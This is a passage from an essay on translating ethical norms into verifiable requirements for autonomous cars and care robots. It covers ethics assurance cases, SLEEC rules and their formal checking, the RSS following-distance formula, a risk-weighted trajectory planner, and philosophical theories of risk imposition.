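In *Agent-centred Approach for Assuring Ethics in Dependable Service Systems*, Šljivo, Lisova and Afshar (2017) use the term "ethics assurance case" for an argument that contains no moral judgement. Its top claim is that the developer has done enough to make users aware of ethically sensitive decisions. Engineers list the decisions that could contribute to a hazard or security threat, then rate each from 0 to 6, with higher ratings for decisions that the user knows less about and has less influence over.

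Their example is a semi-autonomous car that reads a speed-limit sign and slows down. The driver is taking a sick passenger to hospital and didn't know the car could control its own speed. The decision rates 5 because the car makes it and the driver is unaware of it. A decision by an outside company that the driver knew nothing about would rate 6. The developer's evidence that it has informed the driver is a page in the manual, a sticker on the dashboard and an instruction to sellers to explain the function.

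This is easier to carry out than Menon and Alexander's method because nobody has to state what the car ought to do, but it also achieves less. A sticker proves that the information was in the car, but not that anyone understood it. Šljivo and colleagues suggest interviews to test whether people understand a consent form, and the same could work here. The more serious problem is that their argument concerns users, and a pedestrian injured by a design C taxi would not have seen the information on its dashboard.

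Pedestrians can learn of the choice only if the developer publishes it, as Menon and Alexander want. The two acknowledge that nobody asked pedestrians to consent to human drivers either, and that pedestrians can't know how selfish a given driver is. But the developer of an autonomous fleet has a definite choice to publish. For the taxis, it could publish the table of three designs with the chosen row marked.

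### What the profiles can't yet handle

Risk profiles are for choosing among designs that are already ALARP, so the long-term benefit profile is an odd one to include. It permits more risk now in exchange for less later, a trade that Menon doubted and that, according to the manuscript, is not current good practice. In both the 2017 and 2018 papers, Menon and Alexander restrict the profile to refining other profiles, because the developer may be unable to show that the system is ALARP when it goes into service.

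The idea comes from the nuclear industry, where it is easier to defend. Menon and colleagues describe accepting a higher risk for a short time while engineers upgrade a plant or decommission a deteriorating one. The engineers know what work they will do and roughly when the extra risk will end, whereas a car company that releases an unproven fleet relies on a forecast that the cars will improve. Menon and Alexander also cite an estimate that releasing cars once they were slightly safer than existing vehicles, instead of waiting for them to be much safer, would prevent 500,000 deaths over 50 years. This estimate supports releasing cars early only if they already have a small proven advantage.

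Systems that learn in operation cause a different difficulty. The 2018 paper excludes them as infeasible in the near future, while the 2019 article includes them under claim E1. Developers must compare what the car might learn with the behaviour they programmed. This is difficult because learning is mainly useful when developers cannot list in advance everything the car might learn.

Monitoring after release is more promising if it tracks the profile. Suppose the design A taxis learn to drive more assertively, and injuries fall from 40 to 25 among occupants but rise from 20 to 30 among pedestrians and cyclists. The total across all groups drops from 90 to 85. An operator that tracked only the total would report an improvement, although the fleet no longer complies with the city's decision. An operator that checked each group would see the change, and would then have to restore the earlier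 behaviour or ask the city whether it accepts the new distribution.

Some ethical requirements have no risk profile. In 2017, Menon and Alexander acknowledged that the profiles deal only with safety and can't support an argument that a car meets requirements about environmental sustainability or courteous driving. Nor can the profiles support a requirement about images for the care robot that films a woman undressing. Her hospital could enter "discard images after one minute" under B1, and engineers could test it under D1, but no priority among physical risks would connect the two. Engineers have to write that requirement directly and record the hospital's decision with it.

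The 2019 article ends with plans for a case study in transport, defence or healthcare. Menon and Rainer's more recent work concentrates on the earlier step of finding ethical hazards, and describes their workshops as a proof of concept with full validation still to come. At York, Porter and colleagues build a related argument from named ethical principles and use a hypothetical robotaxi service as their example. Both this argument and the one by Šljivo and colleagues therefore rely on illustrations, which can show that a template is coherent but not that a team under commercial pressure would fill it in honestly or consistently.

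Researchers could test consistency fairly easily by giving several engineering teams the same written decision, asking each to produce a risk profile and requirements, and then asking the decision-maker which versions match what they meant. Given the two readings of "fairness in improvement", some teams would probably produce 40, 30 and 20 while others produced 36, 30 and 24, all believing they had followed the instruction.

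## Can conflicting norms be written as rules or numbers that engineers can test?

An instruction in ordinary English to be "fair" could mean different things to different teams. A notation in which each statement has only one meaning would prevent this, and a computer could check requirements written in it. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) explains that engineers need precise, consistent and complete requirements to verify a system, but that conduct that seems obviously reasonable to people is very difficult to specify this way. When norms conflict, the requirement must also determine which one gives way. Researchers have tried to do this with exceptions to a rule, a number in a formula, and weights in a cost function.

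### Rules with exceptions

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes how to turn broad norms into SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. Its example is a robot that helps someone dress at home. The robot recognises speech, watches the user through cameras and can open and close the curtains.

Developers and stakeholders, such as users, carers and lawyers, first choose the principles that matter for the robot's job, including autonomy and privacy. "Respect autonomy" is too abstract to program, so the group chooses something observable to stand in for it, which Townsend and colleagues call a proxy. One proxy for autonomy is following the user's instructions, which leads to a preliminary rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user asks.

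Next, they look for norms that the rule might breach. If the user is undressed, opening the curtains exposes her to the street. The stakeholders judge that privacy matters more here, so they add an exception that if she is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells her why. Then they check the longer rule. A refusal might upset her badly, so they add a second exception that if she is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains even though she is undressed.

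| User's state | Response to "open the curtains" | What prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed and calm | Opens them | Autonomy |
| Undressed and calm | Keeps them closed and explains | Privacy |
| Undressed and highly distressed | Opens them | Autonomy and preventing psychological harm |
| Dressed and highly distressed | Opens them | Autonomy and preventing psychological harm |

A tester can try all four cases. The result of the third depends on the order of the exceptions, because the later one overrides the earlier one. If the stakeholders swapped them, the curtains would stay closed, so the notation has to make this priority explicit. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) criticises earlier versions that translated "unless" as "or", which leads to inconsistencies in rules with several exceptions. Even with one exception, "the robot opens the curtains or the user is undressed" is true whenever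 the user is undressed, whatever the robot does.

The stakeholders decide the order and what "undressed" and "highly distressed" mean, including whether a man in his underwear counts as undressed. The engineers must then define these terms by sensor readings. The robot will expose calm users to the street if it detects distress too readily, and will leave distressed users behind closed curtains if it misses their distress.

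Under a rule of this form, one norm takes full priority in each situation, so the robot can't give up a little privacy for a little autonomy. A human carer might offer a dressing gown and then open the curtains, but the robot will do that only if someone has written it into the rule. Townsend and colleagues accept that no list of exceptions will ever be complete, and they would stop adding exceptions when another round no longer increased confidence in the rule. They mention, for example, that the robot could safely open the curtains at night with the lights off. In another of their examples, the robot closes the curtains before dressing someone unless the home is on the third floor or above, but that exception would no longer protect the person's privacy if someone built a block of flats across the road.

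### Finding the conflicts

People can check one rule with two exceptions by eye, but thirty rules with time limits are much harder to check this way. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translated SLEEC rules into logic and analyzed them with a satisfiability checker, a program that tries to find a situation that matches a description or prove that none exists. SLEEC rules stay close to English, as in `when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed`.

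Eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules for nine systems. The systems included the dressing robot, a hospital triage system and a car that makes way for emergency vehicles. The writers had already reviewed the rules by hand when Feng and colleagues ran the software, which still found these problems:

| Problem | Meaning | Number found |
|---|---|---|
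| Conflict | In some situation, one rule requires what others forbid | 20 |
| Redundancy | Other rules already require everything that this one does | 8 |
| Over-restriction | The rules stop the system from doing its job | 2 |
| Gap | The rules allow something that the writers wanted to prevent | 38 |

For example, the 30-minute curtain rule is redundant if other rules make every such request trigger a signal immediately and require the robot to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal.

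The manual review missed the conflicts, which were easy to overlook because each involved two or three rules and arose only when two or three of a system's 20 to 33 measurements took particular values. The software checked each system in less than a minute. But it doesn't search for every kind of conflict, so finding none doesn't prove that the rules never clash.

The gaps required more judgement. The writers rejected another six gaps that the software had flagged and had to discuss questions such as whether it is bad for patients to be able to disconnect their own health sensors. Software can show that the rules allow this, but it can't determine whether they should. Fixing the problems also made the rulebooks longer. The writers added a rule in 60% of the repairs and deleted one in only 10%. The emergency-vehicle car started with 19 rules and gained 20.

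The rule writers were co-authors of the paper, though Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the people who built the software. No control group tried to find the same problems without the software. The writers said they would have liked to use it while drafting. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes an editor for doing this, which highlights the clauses responsible for each problem.

Finding a conflict between rules does not determine how to fix it. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One rule requires the robot to call emergency services within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Another requires it to call within four minutes of finding the user on the floor, but forbids calling during those four minutes if she doesn't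 assent. Suppose she falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off 30 seconds later. The first rule requires a call within two and a half minutes of the fall, while the second forbids one until four minutes after it.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the contradiction, but it also weakens her refusal when there is no fire, because after a minute the rule no longer stops the robot from calling against her wishes. An exception for smoke alarms would also remove the contradiction, and the robot would still respect her refusal after an ordinary fall. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke alarm priority when they describe the robot's software, so they may intend both changes. The software would accept either one, and the choice depends on how long a robot should respect a refusal.

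They also found that the rule about falls was too restrictive. An unconscious woman cannot assent, so the robot would have treated her silence as a refusal and left her on the floor. In the revised rule, the ban applies only if she is responsive, so the robot now needs to be able to ask whether she is all right and detect an answer. The rule still treats a confused refusal like any other, which is awkward for a robot whose users have cognitive impairments.

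A patient's change of mind can also create a conflict. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a patient who asks a system to stop monitoring vital signs while the assessed risk is high, asks for privacy, and refuses to let the system escalate the matter. Two of the system's rules then conflict, and people have to decide in advance which should take priority because the system may have only seconds to respond.

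### What a proof about the rules covers

Even when the rules are consistent, engineers still need to check that the machine follows them. In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) translate both the rules and a model of the machine's software into a mathematical language in which an event called a "tock" marks each unit of time. A program called a model checker then explores the sequences of events that the model allows. If it finds a sequence that breaks a rule, it gives that sequence to the engineers as a counterexample.

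Calinescu and colleagues give a counterexample for their home robot. In one candidate design, the robot finishes what it is doing before it responds to an emergency. The user falls while it is fetching ingredients for a meal. It abandons the ingredients after three minutes, then takes two more to obtain her assent and call for help, which exceeds the rule's four-minute limit. Engineers might not think to stage a fall at that moment in a laboratory, so being able to find such cases is an advantage over ordinary testing.

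If the model checker finds no counterexample, the engineers have proved that the modelled software follows the rules, provided its information is correct. They haven't proved that the fall detector will pick up a woman lying behind the sofa, or that four minutes is soon enough. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), which puts SLEEC rules into a form that standard logic software can process, still calls for a comprehensive ethical review of the whole system.

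Engineers can also enforce the rules while the machine is running. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), a separate program monitors a robot that guides patients with diabetes through exercise and meals, and corrects its behaviour to follow nine SLEEC rules. De Sanctis and colleagues report that, in simulation and on a real robot, the program kept the robot to the rules and added negligible delay. They could also add or remove rules without rebuilding the rest of the software, which would help a hospital that changed its policy.

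Enforcement makes the robot follow a bad rule as reliably as a good one. If a patient stops exercising early, the robot first offers encouragement. If it has already done so, it asks how the patient is, and if exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues put encouragement before the physical check to avoid unnecessary interruptions. If a patient stops because her knee hurts, the robot may therefore encourage her to continue before asking how she is. They say that the robot's main program should handle severe problems, so someone still has to decide how much pain counts as severe.

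### A formula with a number left open

Getir Yaman and colleagues let rule writers name a quantity without giving its value. In their example of a firefighting drone, the time limit for sounding an alarm stays undefined until someone deploys the drone. Another rule in the example illustrates why it is useful to make such choices visible. It restricts what the drone may do when it starts filming near a person, but the restriction lapses above 35°C because a temperature that high suggests a fire, although in Seville it may be normal July weather.

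The best-known formula with open values is the safe following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). If one car follows another in the same lane, the gap between them should be at least

$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\; v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

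where:

- $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- $\rho$ is the rear car's response time;
- $a$ is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- $b_r$ is the least braking that the rear car will then apply;
- $b_f$ is the hardest that the front car might brake.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car travels before it responds, and the third gives the distance it needs to stop. The last term subtracts the front car's stopping distance. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or about 45 miles per hour. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it might accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². It travels 10.25 metres before braking and 55.1 metres while braking. If the front car might brake at up to 8 m/s², it needs 25 metres to stop, so the gap must be 40.4 metres. If the engineers assume it will brake at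 no more than 6 m/s², the gap shrinks to 32.0 metres.

| Assumed hardest braking by the front car | Required gap | Cars per hour in one lane, if each is 5 metres long |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | About 1,590 |
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | About 1,940 |

The lower assumption lets 22% more cars use the lane. But if the engineers assume 6 m/s² and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car could hit it at about 8 metres per second, or 18 miles per hour. Engineers can use crash tests and brake measurements to find out how often drivers brake that hard, but not to decide how many such collisions to accept in exchange for a shorter journey.

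Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expected regulation to fix these values. IEEE 2846, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in their safety models, including how hard a vehicle ahead may brake. It doesn't prescribe the numbers. A regulator can therefore use it to check that a company has made an assumption about braking, but not to decide whether 6 or 8 is acceptable, and the company will make that decision if no regulator does.

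The form of the formula settles other questions. It protects against the worst case within the assumed limits, however unlikely that case is. It also requires the same gap behind a motorcyclist as behind a lorry if both might brake equally hard, although the motorcyclist would suffer more in a collision. The mathematical guarantee is that the rear car will not hit the front one if it starts with a sufficient gap and both cars stay within the assumed limits. Engineers can test whether the car keeps its distance and brakes at 4 m/s², but it may be unable to brake that hard on an icy road.

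The proposal also contains general rules in English, such as "Right-of-way is given, not taken." *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) translates four of the proposal's six rules into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. It reports that the other two are too vague to translate. One concerns areas with limited visibility, and the other requires a car to avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

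Engineers usually verify cars with a logic of what is possible or necessary. That logic works badly for duties, because whatever is necessary is true, while a car may fail to do what it ought to do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas wanted to derive what the car should do after such a failure. For example, if it shouldn't have pulled out to overtake but did, it now ought to get back into its lane. In the logic they chose, the designer gives each possible future a value, and the car ought to do whatever all of its best available actions guarantee. Choosing the values is an open judgement, and the logic determines which duties follow from them.

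The translation exposed several problems. A car that can no longer avoid hitting the vehicle in front can't obey a plain duty not to hit it, so Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replaced this with a duty not to cause a collision the car could avoid. The right-of-way rule needed an addition, because traffic stops if nobody may take priority and nobody has to give it. Their first translation of that rule also implied, absurdly, that a car sliding through a junction on a wet road would have a duty to make everyone else give way.

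Their most serious finding is that the Mobileye proposal in effect allows cars to facilitate accidents between others. The proposal makes a car responsible only for avoiding collisions that involve itself. If it brakes repeatedly for no reason, the driver behind does the same, and a third car hits that driver, the first car has still met its responsibility. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that, in their logic, failing to refrain from facilitating an accident is equivalent to facilitating it. The driverless taxis that obstructed fire engines in San Francisco similarly avoided collisions but endangered other people.

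The result is limited because, in this logic, a car brings about an accident only if its action guarantees one, and pointless braking usually just makes one more likely. The proposal still has a gap, which a car could exploit while satisfying the distance formula. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also provide an algorithm that checks whether a model of a car has a given duty. Engineers would then have to show separately that the car fulfils that duty.

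### Several principles in one cost function

A following distance deals with one danger at a time, but a car overtaking a cyclist may have to balance the cyclist's safety against that of its passenger and an oncoming driver. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that calculates this balance. It generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each poses to every nearby road user, picks the path with the best score, and then repeats the process for the next moment.

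Risk is again probability times harm, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The planner gets the probability from a neural network that predicts how other road users will move. Harm depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed:

$$\Delta v_1=\frac{m_2\,s}{m_1+m_2},\qquad s^2=v_1^2+v_2^2-2v_1v_2\cos\theta$$

where $\Delta v_1$ is the change in the first party's speed, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the two parties, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are their speeds, $\theta$ is the angle between their directions, and $s$ is their speed relative to each other. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 13 metres per second hits a cyclist from behind, and the cyclist and bicycle weigh 90 kilograms and are travelling at 5 metres per second, the cyclist's speed changes by 7.5 metres per second and the car's by less than 0.5. Geisslinger and colleagues used American crash records to convert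 such changes into the probability of serious injury or worse. They left out age and gender, and they chose not to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. A developer who adopts the planner adopts these judgements with it.

The planner also has a *maximum acceptable risk*. If overtaking the cyclist would exceed it, the car stays behind. If every available path exceeds it, the planner chooses among them based only on risk, not comfort or speed. The maximum is therefore a strong preference that the car may override when it has no alternative.

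The cost of a path's risk combines four principles:

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

- $J_B$ is the average risk to everyone nearby.
- $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between each pair of people.
- $J_M$ is the worst harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power $\gamma$ of at least 1.
- $J_R$ is a reduction for the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, such as a driver who breaks a traffic rule.
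- $w_B$, $w_E$ and $w_M$ are the weights.

A simplified example with invented risks shows what the weights do. It leaves out $J_M$ and $J_R$.

| Path | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | $J_B$ | $J_E$ | Cost if both weights are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 6 |
| Move towards the centre line | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Swerve late | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

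A planner that minimised only the average would pass close to the cyclist. It would move towards the centre line once $w_E$ exceeded a tenth of $w_B$. Like a risk profile, the weights express a priority, but the car reapplies the weights at every moment of the journey.

The last row shows a weakness in the function's form. Swerving late makes nobody safer than passing close does, and it exposes two people to six times the risk. Yet with equal weights, the two paths score the same. If equality had slightly more weight and the middle path were blocked, the planner would swerve. This is the same mistake as making a detector worse at detecting adults so that it detects them no better than children. Engineers could prevent it by discarding any path that, compared with another available path, is worse for someone and better for nobody.

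Equal weights don't give the principles equal influence either. If the worst possible harm is 0.4, $J_M$ is 0.4 when $\gamma$ is 1 but about 0.0001 when $\gamma$ is 10. The other terms are usually small because they include the low probability of a crash. Changing $\gamma$ can therefore make concern for the worst-off person dominate the decision or have almost no effect on it, without any change to the weights.

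The responsibility term needs particular care because it subtracts a responsible person's risk from the cost. Geisslinger and colleagues reuse the weight $w_B$ there so that the planner will never increase that person's risk for no benefit. Their printed formulas don't achieve this, because $J_B$ divides the total risk by the number of road users, but $J_R$ is an undivided sum. With three road users, a pedestrian whom the planner rates as half responsible would add a third of her risk to the cost and subtract half of it, so the cost would fall as her risk rose. This is probably a slip in the notation, since the stated aim is the opposite. Engineers could catch the error in the software by setting $w_E$ to zero, raising only her risk and checking that the cost goes up.

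Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some taken from recorded traffic and others designed to be dangerous, either by them or by other researchers. They set all the ethical weights equal and compared the planner with a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero, they examined the 100 highest for each group of road users.

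Both planners that considered risk made everyone safer than the standard one did. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one kept the car's own risk similar and substantially reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Their risk fell by more than the car's rose, but it was still higher than the car's because a collision does them more harm.

The simulated accidents only partly supported this result, because total harm to everyone outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the small number of accidents and inaccuracies in the risk model. The lower risk figures are therefore stronger evidence that the planner reduces risk as estimated by its own model than that fewer people outside the car would be hurt. The researchers left out the responsibility principle because the other road users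 followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car, so the experiment provides no evidence about how that principle would work.

Engineers can check that the planner computes the costs correctly and always picks the lowest-cost path from the best available category. They can't verify the weights this way, because there are no correct values to compare them with. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a social consensus among road users, and plan studies of what people prefer. Most people couldn't say whether $w_E$ should be 0.05 or 0.2, but they could look at the first two rows of the table and say which path the car should take. An engineer could then work out which weights would produce that answer.

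## Can the translation stay neutral between ethical theories?

An engineer who works backwards from the path people choose to the weights that produce it doesn't need to know why they chose it. One person may have wanted the fewest injuries, while another believes that a cyclist has a right to more room. This suggests a general argument that engineers can turn ethical decisions into requirements without taking sides in moral philosophy:

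1. Ethical theories lead to different answers about which risks a machine may impose.
2. Engineers can express each of those answers as safety requirements.
3. Engineers can therefore do their work without deciding which theory is right.

Menon and Alexander say the ethics assurance case prescribes no principles and suits a range of ethical and decision-making theories. In their earlier manuscript, they limit the range to "credible ethical motivations", so somebody still has to judge which motivations are credible.

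Few people dispute that ethical theories lead to different answers. It is less clear that engineers can express every theory as safety requirements, because a theory may not give an answer about risk, or the method may have no way to represent the answer.

### Four verdicts on three taxis

Designs A, B and C for a city's taxis each injure 90 people but divide the injuries differently. A utilitarian, who wants the least total harm no matter who suffers it, would be indifferent between them if all injuries were equally bad. But if an injury to a pedestrian or cyclist is typically twice as bad as one to somebody inside a car, the total harm is 110 for A, 120 for B and 135 for C, and the utilitarian chooses A.

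A prioritarian gives more weight to a benefit if the person who receives it is worse off. If "worse off" means "at greater risk", one simple way to apply this is to square each person's risk before adding up, so that high risks count for more:

$$\sum_g n_g\left(\frac{I_g}{n_g}\right)^2$$

Here $n_g$ is the relative number of people in a group and $I_g$ is the number of injuries among them. If the three groups are the same size, the scores are 2,900 for A, 2,700 for B and 3,150 for C, so B is best. If there are two other drivers and three pedestrians or cyclists for every taxi passenger, the scores are about 2,183, 1,650 and 1,350, so C is best. A prioritarian who cares about how people end up, not the chances they faced, might be as indifferent between the designs as the utilitarian, because every design leaves 90 people injured. One who thinks pedestrians are worse off because they tend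 to be poorer might choose A.

A contractualist asks whether anyone could reasonably reject an arrangement, and compares individuals' complaints instead of adding them up. Pedestrians can complain that C makes them less safe than human drivers did, a complaint nobody has about A or B. If people may also complain that another design would have been safer for them, and the groups are the same size, the comparison favours B, because its largest complaint is 15 injuries, compared with 25 under A (40 passengers injured instead of 15) and 25 under C.

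All three designs endanger pedestrians, as human drivers do. Before comparing the totals, a rights theorist would ask whether the pedestrians agreed to this risk and what they get in return. C is the hardest to justify to them because it raises their risk, but she would not accept A just because it injures fewer of them.

Engineers could write target injury rates for whichever design any of these people chose, so the neutrality argument holds in a narrow sense. But the four needed different facts to choose, including the severity of injuries, the size of each group, people's incomes and the benefits they receive. If engineers collect only injury counts, some theories become much easier to apply than others.

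### Theories without a ready answer

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, doubts that the main ethical theories have a satisfactory answer when outcomes are uncertain. He argues that moral philosophers mostly assumed that people know what their actions will lead to, and left uncertainty to decision theorists. The result is what he calls the causal dilution problem: even if we know how a theory applies to an action that will have a given outcome, we still have to work out how it applies to an action that only might have that outcome.

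Utilitarians usually weight each possible outcome by its probability rather than judge an action by what actually happens. If only the actual outcome counted, an engineer who sent a heavy load over a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing would have acted rightly if the bridge held. Few people would accept that, and she could not have known beforehand that she was acting rightly. Hansson agrees that probability weighting works well for large numbers of similar events. If compulsory seat belts cut expected road deaths from 400 to 300 a year, about 100 more people will survive each year. The argument is less compelling for a rare disaster, because chance does not even out. Probability weighting therefore suits a taxi fleet that repeats the same manoeuvre millions of times better than an automated missile-warning system, where a single failure can be disastrous.

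Hansson argues that a rational person doesn't have to follow the averages, even when they are reliable. In his example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and the only available repairman would have a 90% chance of dying if he went in. Releasing the gas would spare him but give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if the gas is released. A control system that minimised expected deaths would keep the gas in and wait for the repairman, but a manager might refuse to send him because it would be unfair to put so much risk on one person.

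Rights theorists have a different difficulty in deciding which risks to allow. If your right to life forbade others to do anything that might kill you, nobody would be allowed to drive in your town. Rights theorists could say that the right doesn't cover risks below a certain probability, but the philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out that their tradition counts stealing even a penny as a violation. Because the tradition sets no minimum size for harms that are certain, it offers no obvious way to set a minimum probability for large harms. Hansson concludes that the threshold would have to come from outside the theory.

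Contract theorists could require everyone's actual consent, which would let any one person stop others from driving or burning coal. Or they could ask what people would agree to under fair conditions, but those people would need a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and philosophers disagree about which rule they would adopt.

Hansson therefore asks when others may override the right against imposed risk, which Lundgren took from him. He tries five answers:

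| Others may expose a person to a risk only if... | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| a greater benefit to anyone outweighs it | She can bear the danger purely for someone else's profit |
| a greater benefit to her outweighs it | Strangers' driving does her no good, so she could stop all traffic |
| she gains, or she and others accept the same risk from each other and she gains from the arrangement | Drivers can exchange risks, but people who live near two different factories cannot |
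| it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | A lower class could do all the dangerous work and gain almost nothing |
| it belongs to an *equitable* system that works to her advantage | Someone has to specify what this means in practice |

Hansson proposes the last rule as a preliminary criterion. To apply it, the city would have to show a pedestrian that its transport system benefits her and gives her a fair share of the advantages. Design C might pass if pedestrians also used the taxis, and A might fail if the taxis drove through poor districts but picked up passengers only in rich ones. An engineer could turn part of this into a requirement that at least X% of pick-ups be in the districts where the taxis drive most. However, a utilitarian would reject the rule as a general test, so although it improves on a comparison of totals in several ways, it is no more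 neutral.

### What a risk number leaves out

An engineer who multiplies likelihood by severity gets the same number whether people take a risk themselves or impose it on someone else. Hansson thinks agency, intention and consent should also affect how we judge a risk. He attributes part of the dispute over nuclear power to this difference, since supporters emphasise how small the risk is, while opponents object to the act of risking a calamity.

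Suppose a surgical robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring a patient who understands and has accepted the risk, while a badly shielded scanner poses the same risk to a visitor in the next corridor who doesn't know about it. Only the visitor has been wronged. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* notes that expected-utility calculations make no moral distinction between endangering oneself for some advantage and endangering someone else for the same advantage.

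Intention is missing too. A military drone might be equally likely to kill a civilian whether its commander is targeting her or a radar beside her house. The law of war forbids targeting her, but may allow an attack on the radar if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive.

The number also doesn't distinguish doing harm from allowing it. *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason* (Brändle and Schmidt, 2021) discusses a car that has a 99% chance of killing one party if it changes direction and a 99% chance of killing another if it doesn't. Someone who believes that killing is worse than letting die may want the car to stay on course. The same disagreement could arise over an infusion pump. Suppose nurses' mistakes in setting doses would kill 10 patients a year across a health service. A pump that corrected doses automatically would save all 10 but kill 2 other patients by changing doses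 that the nurses had set correctly.

It may be desirable for a risk number to omit some concerns. Hansson notes that societies spend far more to rescue trapped miners, whose names everybody knows, than to prevent the deaths of people nobody can identify in advance. A risk number leaves out this preference, which is hard to defend when the suffering is the same.

Probability may also be the wrong measure of risk. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, distinguishes risk as the probability of harm from risk as how abnormal circumstances would have to be for the harm to occur. One pump might be built to give a fatal dose to one patient in a million, chosen at random, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal fault. Both are equally likely to kill a patient, but only the second would have to malfunction to do so. A rights theorist might accept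 the second pump and reject the first, and a limit on probability could not capture the reason.

Engineers can put some of the missing information back. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, first sorts people by whether they are exposed to the risk, benefit from it or make the decision. The analyst then looks for troubling combinations of these roles and considers each person's balance of risk and benefit, the overall distribution, rights and power. For the taxis, the first step might look like this:

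| | Exposed to the risk? | Benefits? | Decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Yes | Yes | Only whether to ride |
| Pedestrian who never takes a taxi | Yes | Perhaps slightly | No |
| Taxi company | No | Yes | Yes, within the city's rules |

The pedestrian and the company are in opposite positions, but a table of injuries doesn't show this. Menon and Alexander partly recognize it when they write that a developer may own nearly all the risk of driving decisions without being personally exposed to it. Their template records who bears each risk, and a developer could easily add two columns for who benefits and who decides. More theorists could then use the method, though it would still need separate entries for intention and for the difference between killing and letting die.

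### The test that comes first

A developer using risk profiles chooses only among designs whose risks are already as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This limits neutrality more than any column missing from the profiles does, because some theorists would choose a design that is not ALARP.

A design D could cost the same as A but injure 50 passengers, 35 other drivers, and 15 pedestrians and cyclists. Everyone would still be safer than with human drivers. A person who gives priority to those who never chose to ride might prefer D, because it injures 15 pedestrians and cyclists while A injures 20. But D injures 100 people in total and A injures 90, so D is not ALARP, and the developer would discard it before anyone discussed ethics. Total harm would decide which designs were eligible, and concern for pedestrians could only break a tie.

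ALARP is an ethical position, as are its alternatives. It is not purely utilitarian, since in Britain it applies only below a limit on each individual's risk and requires spending beyond the point where costs equal benefits. Ersdal and Aven (2008), in *Risk informed decision-making and its ethical basis*, evaluate cost-benefit analysis, minimum safety criteria, ALARP and the precautionary principle in light of utilitarianism and the duty-based ethics of Kant, Rawls and Habermas. An engineer who uses any of the four adopts part of an ethical theory, even if they treat it as mere procedure. Cost-benefit analysis fits utilitarianism most easily. A minimum criterion resembles a right because no benefit to others can justify violating it, while the precautionary principle can justify avoiding a catastrophe that nobody can yet assign a probability.

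Absolute limits also rest on contestable assumptions. Aven (2007) identifies two in *On the Ethical Justification for the Use of Risk Acceptance Criteria*: that low accident risk is valuable in itself, and that analysts can measure risk accurately. If an estimate of 1 in 20,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true risk might be 1 in 2,000. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would then give people less protection than it appears to.

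The law requires developers in Britain to follow ALARP, but the engineers could still show the city design D and explain why they had to reject it. Otherwise, the city might believe that A was the safest option for pedestrians.

### Rights as limits, outcomes as costs

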